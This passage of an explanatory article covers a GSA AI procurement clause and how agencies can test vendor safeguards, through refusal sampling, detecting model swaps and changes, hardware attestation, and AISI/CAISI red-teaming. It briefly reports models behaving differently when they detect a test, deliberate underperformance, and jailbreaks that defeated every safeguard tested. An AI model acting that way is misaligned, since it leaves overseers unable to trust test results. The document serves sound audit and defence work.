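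Anex-Ries thought the "reasonable efforts" wording also left some room for officials to put political pressure on vendors. But he considered the shorter text a better balance and expected it to do much less harm than the earlier drafts.

### Can the vendor still monitor for misuse?

The clause gives vendors no comparable right to check how agencies use a model, and its data rules may restrict the monitoring that vendors already do. The March draft required "eyes off" handling of government data. Vendor staff could read the data only when "strictly necessary" to provide the system or respond to an incident, and they had to log their access where the government could see it.

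The March draft took its definition of an incident from a federal information-security law that includes violations of "acceptable use policies", so a vendor might have argued that a breach of its usage policy counted. But that law is mainly about protecting government information and computer systems, and the draft overrode any vendor policy that conflicted with its own terms.

The rule could also have clashed with providers' existing conditions. Anthropic, for example, requires human review for Claude Fable 5 models on Amazon's cloud, so a contractor selling one would have had to restrict human review while accepting a condition that allows it. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), its August response to the revised draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that companies that build products on other firms' models cannot stop those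 firms from reviewing content.

The final text allows hosting, support and security providers to access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That probably permits an automatic filter that checks requests as they arrive, since the filter is part of the service. A provider would find it harder to justify keeping requests for a month so that staff could look for patterns of surveillance, unless the agency had agreed.

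Vendors may have more freedom with logs, which GSA removed from the definition of the model's outputs. But GSA also defined "government usage context" to cover records that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities and workloads. Suppose a classifier flags 400 requests about tracking individuals in a month, across all customers. That total reveals little about any one agency. If a breakdown showed that 380 came from a single immigration office, the vendor would know where to ask questions, but the breakdown would also reveal what the office was working on. The clause appears to protect such breakdowns, even though they would be the most useful records for detecting misuse.

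Government data needs protection because a vendor's employee could leak the targets of an investigation, or the company could use what it learned to sell more services. Tillipman had proposed a very similar test at a July listening session, and she thinks the definition helps clarify which data the government should protect. McSherry also called strong data protections "a good thing", although EFF campaigns against government surveillance. These protections keep sensitive information from companies, but they leave the government with most of the evidence of its own conduct.

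An agency could reduce this conflict by authorising in the contract a limited review for misuse, or by giving its inspector general access to the flagged requests. The clause does not appear to require either.

### Resellers that do not control the model

Many companies that sell AI to the government did not develop the underlying model. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and uses a model under a standard click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. Under the March draft, the company would still have been responsible for whether the model's provider followed every part of the clause.

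If the provider's filter had then blocked a lawful request, the reseller would have been in breach even though it could not change the filter. If the reseller had bypassed the filter, the provider might have ended the reseller's access for violating the usage policy. The clause took priority over the provider's terms in the sale to the government, but it could not change the provider's separate agreement with the reseller.

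The September text is less strict. The prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government, must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It can support this with their statements and with existing security certifications or audit reports. It must also pass the relevant duties to subcontractors that handle government data. These will include many model providers, because the reseller sends them the government's requests.

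An agency may still end up auditing paperwork. For example, a reseller might have on file a provider's statement that the provider has not weakened any safeguards. The reseller can't inspect the model to check this, though it could test the model from outside, much as the agency can.

The reporting deadlines also depend on when the reseller learns of a violation. Suppose a provider discovers a violation on June 1 and tells the reseller on June 20. If the reseller had no earlier knowledge, its 72-hour deadline would run until June 23, more than three weeks after the provider's discovery. The reseller could shorten that delay by requiring prompt notice in its agreement with the provider, but a small reseller may lack the bargaining power to get that term.

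The duty to make reasonable efforts is awkward for resellers too. It covers how a contractor designs, trains and configures a model, but a reseller may control only the configuration. A reseller could reasonably be expected to compare models before choosing one, test its own product and turn off settings that make answers less reliable, but it could not retrain the model to fix a fault that an agency found.

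Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, may never see the government's data. PSC objected that the June draft's duties would be unworkable for them, and Bruce Andrews of NVIDIA argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted that approach. It also excused fully open models from some rules on foreign control, but only if their developers publish the code and data as well as the weights.

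### A policy before a formal rule

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and some companies remained unhappy. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but warned that some provisions could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

The clause's critics disagreed over the use of a class deviation. McSherry thought GSA should have completed a formal rulemaking first. Tillipman supported the faster route because the government had gone "too long without adequate AI protections", and she thought companies had a fair chance to comment. She has a point, since agencies were already buying these models and would otherwise have had no standard right to test them.

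Anex-Ries was more concerned about whether agency staff were ready to apply the new terms. The right to run tests is of little use to an agency with nobody to write the questions or interpret the answers. GSA could help by building a shared set of tests, but each agency would still need to add questions about its own work. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has not set a date.

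## Testing a promised safeguard: what experiments show a buyer can learn

A right to test a model, such as the one in the General Services Administration's new clause, is only as useful as the tests an agency can run. If a vendor promises that its AI service will refuse to help track people because of their political activity, the agency has to establish exactly what the vendor promised, how often the service refuses, whether the model it tested is the one that answers its staff, and whether that model stays the same. Counting refusals is fairly easy, but identifying the model behind the service is much harder, especially if the vendor wants to hide a change.

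### Turning the promise into a test

A promise to "refuse to help track people" is too vague to test consistently. A service might decline to say where a protest organiser lives but agree to sort a list of marchers by how often they attended, and testers could disagree about whether that is a failure. The wording also leaves unclear whether the promise covers the model alone or the model with its filters, and how many failures would put the vendor in breach.

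A testable version of the promise might require the service to refuse at least 99% of requests of the kinds listed in an annex when it runs at the filter settings supplied to the agency. An answer might count as a refusal only if it contains none of the requested information. The agency would write its own test requests from the annex and keep them secret. It should also send permitted requests, because a service that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

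Vendors already have documents that could serve as such an annex. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards under voluntary agreements. The materials Anthropic gave both bodies included "specific prohibited requests and evaluation criteria", according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An ordinary agency could ask for the same kind of detail before signing a contract.

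### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the agency sends 300 forbidden requests and the service refuses them all. The service may still fail sometimes, because 300 requests can easily miss a rare failure. If *p* is the failure rate, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

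The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. A service that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests slightly less than 5% of the time, so if it passes them all, the agency can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A rate just below 1% would still be possible, and it would let through almost 100 of every 10,000 forbidden requests.

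| Tests, all refused | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 10,000 forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

If the service fails once in 300 tests, the observed failure rate is 0.3%, but the upper bound on the true rate rises to about 1.6%. The agency could neither confirm the 99% promise nor show that the vendor had broken it.

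The same arithmetic applies to the Pentagon's worry that a vendor might train hidden refusals into a model. If a refusal affects one military request in 100,000, the department would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The tests also have to be independent. An agency might write 30 scenarios and reword each of them ten times. If the service treats all ten versions of a scenario alike, they count as one test, so the agency has only 30 tests and the bound is 10%.

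The bound applies only to the kinds of request that the agency sampled. Suppose all 300 test questions are short English sentences, but staff later send 10,000 forbidden requests, of which 8,000 are short English sentences and 2,000 are spreadsheets with a brief instruction. The bound implies at most about 80 failures among the 8,000. Because the agency tested no spreadsheets, the service could fail on all 2,000 of them, and the true failure rate could be as high as 21%. The agency could fix this by running 300 tests on each type, provided it knew that both types existed.

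Such gaps occur in practice. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI noted that safeguards can be uneven even within one category of misuse, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly.

The bound also applies only to users who ask in the ordinary way and accept a refusal. Users can circumvent safeguards, so a determined user may succeed far more often than a random sample suggests. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. AISI observed this in a few cases when it reviewed more than 2,700 transcripts of its own test runs.

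### Which model is answering

A refusal test is of little use if the service later sends staff's requests to a different model. A provider might do this to save money or cope with heavy demand. The substitute could be a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the same parameters less precisely. A quantized copy usually performs almost as well as the original, but its refusals may differ.

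Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect such a swap. They worked mainly with open-weight models, so they could run both the genuine model and a quantized copy.

| Check | What the tester does | Result with quantized copies |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Trains a program to tell the two versions' writing apart | About 50% accuracy, no better than guessing |
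| Identity questions | Asks the model what it is, 500 times | Often reveals the model's family and developer, but not reliably its size or whether it is quantized |
| Statistical comparison | Compares many answers from the service with answers from a reference copy | Weak for smaller models, and no better than chance for larger ones when the copy supplied only 20% of the answers |
| Exam questions | Compares scores on standard tests | Usually similar: 78.2% and 77.8% for one large model on a general-knowledge exam |
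| Log probabilities | Compares the numerical likelihoods the model assigns to possible next words | The strongest signal, but the service has to supply the numbers |

A model swap is easier to detect when the two models differ more. Earlier researchers used the same kind of text classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and to tell larger and smaller versions of one model apart with about 80% accuracy.

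Even an honest provider's answers may not match those from a reference copy of the same model, so an agency can't treat a mismatch as proof of substitution. Cai and colleagues switched off the randomness in two models' answers and sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of the models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because the services used different hardware and software.

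A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or it could stop supplying log probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-based method available to users worked reliably against a provider determined to cheat.

Detection methods published in 2026 need fewer resources and wrongly flag fewer honest providers, but they have not solved the problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces IRIS, an audit that works from a limited number of answers. IRIS flagged a different underlying model in 78% of runs, and flagged a small change to the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, in only 8%. However, it also raised a flag in 61% of runs when the provider kept the same model but changed how much it reasoned before answering. This isn't a model swap, but it still matters to a safety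 tester because a model that reasons less may also refuse differently.

IRIS also underestimated how many answers came from another model. When all of them did, its average estimate was about half, so an agency that relied on it could conclude that the problem was half its actual size.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect providers that replace only a fraction of the answers. Honest providers differ in their temperature settings and hidden instructions, so the method compares a service with a range of legitimate configurations and checks whether too many of its answers would be unusual under all of them. The company reports that the method catches low rates of substitution with few queries and outperformed two earlier kinds of test under the same conditions.

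These methods need a reference to compare the service with. For an open-weight model, the agency can run its own copy. For a closed model such as Claude, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a reference fingerprint for each model and then tests relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Its main benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families, including Claude and GPT. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compares relays' answers with those from the developers' official services.

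This approach could help an agency that buys through a reseller, which could use the developer's own service as the reference. It would not reveal a change the developer made to that service, because the reference would change too. Imitation is another problem. *What the Middleman Delivers* cites research in which a weaker model was given extra training to copy a stronger model's fingerprint.

Most of this work is about providers that cheat customers by supplying a cheaper model. An agency checking a safeguard worries instead that the vendor could train the same underlying model a little further and so weaken the refusals the agency had tested. An audit designed to ignore small adjustments might miss this change.

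### Checking whether the model changes

An agency can detect small changes in a service by comparing its current behaviour with its past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the letter "x" every hour and recorded the likelihoods that the model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its answer. These likelihoods fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the researchers looked for a lasting shift in their averages. In laboratory trials on five open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of additional training, far less than a vendor would need to change a model's behaviour noticeably.

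They then followed 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, although customers might expect a published model to stay the same. The 19 OpenAI services showed no change.

The researchers had no independent record of when providers changed their models, so they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and may have missed some changes. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. An agency with a contractual right to be told about changes would have a better chance of getting an answer than the researchers did.

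Checking a service every hour with this method would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices the researchers used, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, supplied them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that removes that requirement. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. A tiny change in the model can break the tie and change which word appears. To find these prompts, the tester sets the temperature as low as possible, sends each of many random prompts three times, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services the researchers tested. The tester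 later sends the same prompts again and checks whether the mix of answers has changed.

The researchers tried the method on 131 services running 78 models. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only the text of the answers.

Checks like these can find changes that the vendor has missed. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A clause that requires vendors to report changes can't reveal the ones they haven't noticed.

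Neither method can identify what changed, so an alarm could mean new hardware, a software update or a retrained model. The agency should therefore treat it as a reason to repeat the refusal test.

They would also probably miss a change to a filter. A classifier that blocks requests to track protesters will not react to the letter "x", so the vendor could loosen it without affecting the answers the tester monitors. For a service that relies on filters, as OpenAI's does, the agency would have to keep sending forbidden requests, including some that the filter only just blocks. If the filter let through a request it had always blocked, the agency would know that something had changed.

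### Hardware attestation

A chip can provide stronger evidence of which model is running. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. In a process called attestation, the chip computes digital fingerprints of the software and model loaded there and signs them with a key that only the chip holds. The buyer then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the version it tested.

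If the fingerprints match, the buyer knows that the tested version is running in that protected area, without having to trust the provider or infer the model's identity from its writing. A quantized copy would have a different fingerprint, even if its answers were almost the same.

Attestation slows a service only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA chip with and without attestation. With 64 requests at once, attestation reduced total output by less than 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first word. With one request at a time, it reduced output by about 15%. Results might differ for a large commercial service.

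The provider has to cooperate, and the buyer has to know which fingerprints to expect. Cai and colleagues note that this requires open-source software around the model and a reliable way to distribute or verify the fingerprints. A vendor could keep its weights secret and publish only their fingerprint, but the buyer would need evidence that the fingerprint belonged to the model it had tested. The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

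Attestation connects an agency's test results to the service it uses, but does not show how a model behaves. A model that helps track protesters can have a valid fingerprint. If the agency tested version A on Monday and the chip attests to version A on Friday, the agency knows that Monday's results still apply to the model. They apply to the whole service only if the filters also run in the protected area and the attestation covers their settings. The agency also needs assurance that its requests go to that machine.

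A vendor could use attestation too. If the Pentagon ran Claude Gov in a protected area and sent Anthropic the signed statement, Anthropic could confirm that its monitor was still in place without reading any prompts, but it wouldn't know what the military was using the model for.

### What the government institutes tested

AISI and CAISI have had far more access than an ordinary buyer. Anthropic gave them several versions of its classifiers before deployment, models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards work, and the classifiers' scores. In one case, their findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because a simple fix would not have been enough.

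OpenAI gave AISI models with some protections removed, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off particular protections so AISI could test the others separately. From May 2025 the two teams met about once a week while AISI looked for weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI fixed problems in its classifiers, product settings and policy enforcement.

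CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI's attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The test was about outsiders hijacking the product, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's models refuse forbidden requests.

The public knows about these tests mainly from the companies whose products the institutes examined. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, does the same. Neither company published a refusal rate from the tests, so a buyer couldn't use the posts to check a promised refusal rate of 99%.

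AISI has published its own figures without naming the systems. It measures how long an expert takes to find a method that defeats a system's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. Finding one took 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI found such a method for every system it tested.

An agency could write a similar measure into a contract, for example by requiring a safeguard to withstand 40 hours of expert testing. This would complement the refusal rate, which describes how the safeguard responds to ordinary users. The result would depend on the testers' skill and knowledge of the system, so the contract would have to specify both. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another approach, in which many participants compete to find new attacks.

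Safeguards that work well on one subject may not work well on another. Both systems AISI compared were defending against biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well, and safeguards on other subjects were often much easier to defeat. AISI suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate work. Surveillance has many legitimate uses, since police, intelligence analysts and fraud investigators all have lawful reasons to ask about people's movements. A vendor's strong biological safeguards are therefore little evidence that its model will refuse to track protesters.

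More capable models aren't necessarily better protected either. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science exam and its resistance to attack. A buyer that moves to a newer version should retest the safeguards, even if the vendor describes the new version as better in every way.

The institutes' recent work also covers models that customers can alter. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal was an effective safeguard, but further training could undo it. An agency that fine-tunes such a model should repeat the tests afterwards.

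### What each level of access can confirm

With black-box access, an agency can count refusals but can't tell which safeguard produced them. Suppose a service stops 980 of 1,000 forbidden requests. The model itself may have refused only 700, while a filter caught 280 of the remaining 300. If someone later switches the filter off, failures will rise from 20 to 300. A tester who can run the model without its filter, as AISI could with OpenAI's system, would discover this in advance.

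Some vendor promises concern what happened before the agency received the model. For instance, OpenAI promised the Pentagon not to supply models without safety training. A black-box test might reveal a model that refuses nothing, but only OpenAI's training records could show what training the model had received.

| Access | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | How often the service refuses requests like those in the sample | Which safeguard caused a refusal, and usually which model answered |
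| Separate control of filters, with their scores | Whether the model or a filter stopped a request, and by how wide a margin | Whether the vendor keeps the same settings after the test |
| The model's weights | Exactly which version the tester has, and the effect of any alteration | What the vendor intended, and how outside filters behave |
| Training records | Whether the vendor trained the model to refuse what it promised, or anything it didn't disclose | Whether the training worked, and whether the records are complete |
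| Usage logs | What staff asked, and whether the service answered | Why they asked, and under what legal authority |

A tester with access to the weights can also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. AISI compared this approach with a monitor that read only the model's answers and written reasoning. With small models, the internal check stayed accurate on difficult tasks, while the monitor became less accurate. Both lost accuracy with a larger model and a more complex task. Access to the weights therefore helps, but it doesn't make detecting deliberate underperformance dependable.

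A party can have one level of access without the others. An agency may have full access to the weights but no training records, for example, while a vendor that holds all the training records may never see a log. The agency should therefore decide which promise it wants to check before it negotiates access. To check how its own staff use the model, it needs logs, and access to the weights would add almost nothing.

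### Why a perfect refusal test cannot settle a surveillance ban

Whether a surveillance ban applies to a request depends on facts the request may not reveal, such as the person's nationality or the analyst's reason for asking. If the agency tested 300 pairs of requests, each with a lawful and a forbidden request in identical words, a model that refused every forbidden request would also refuse every lawful one.

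The agency could state the purpose in each test question, such as by asking the model to track a man *because* he organised a protest. A good model might refuse all 300. The 1% bound would then apply only to requests that state a forbidden purpose. If only 500 of 10,000 forbidden requests do so, the bound implies at most about five failures among those 500. It does not cover the other 9,500, which the service may answer as though they were lawful.

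A vendor could instead require analysts to fill in a form with the person's nationality and the legal authority for each search. The agency could then test whether the service refuses when an analyst enters "American" and no valid authority. That would properly test the form, but the service would still depend on analysts to fill it in truthfully.

To find out whether they do, someone has to compare requests with the case files behind them. By the same sampling arithmetic, if an inspector with the right clearance draws 300 requests at random from the logs and finds a lawful purpose for every one, at most about 1% of all requests are likely to be forbidden. In a log of 10 million requests, that could still be 100,000. If only 100 of the 10 million were forbidden, the inspector's sample would have a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

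A classifier can narrow the search, even though most of its flags are false. If one flag in 600 is for a forbidden request, as in the example of OpenAI's classifiers, the inspector would have to check about 1,800 flagged case files for a 95% chance of finding a forbidden request. At an hour per file, that would take one person about 45 working weeks.
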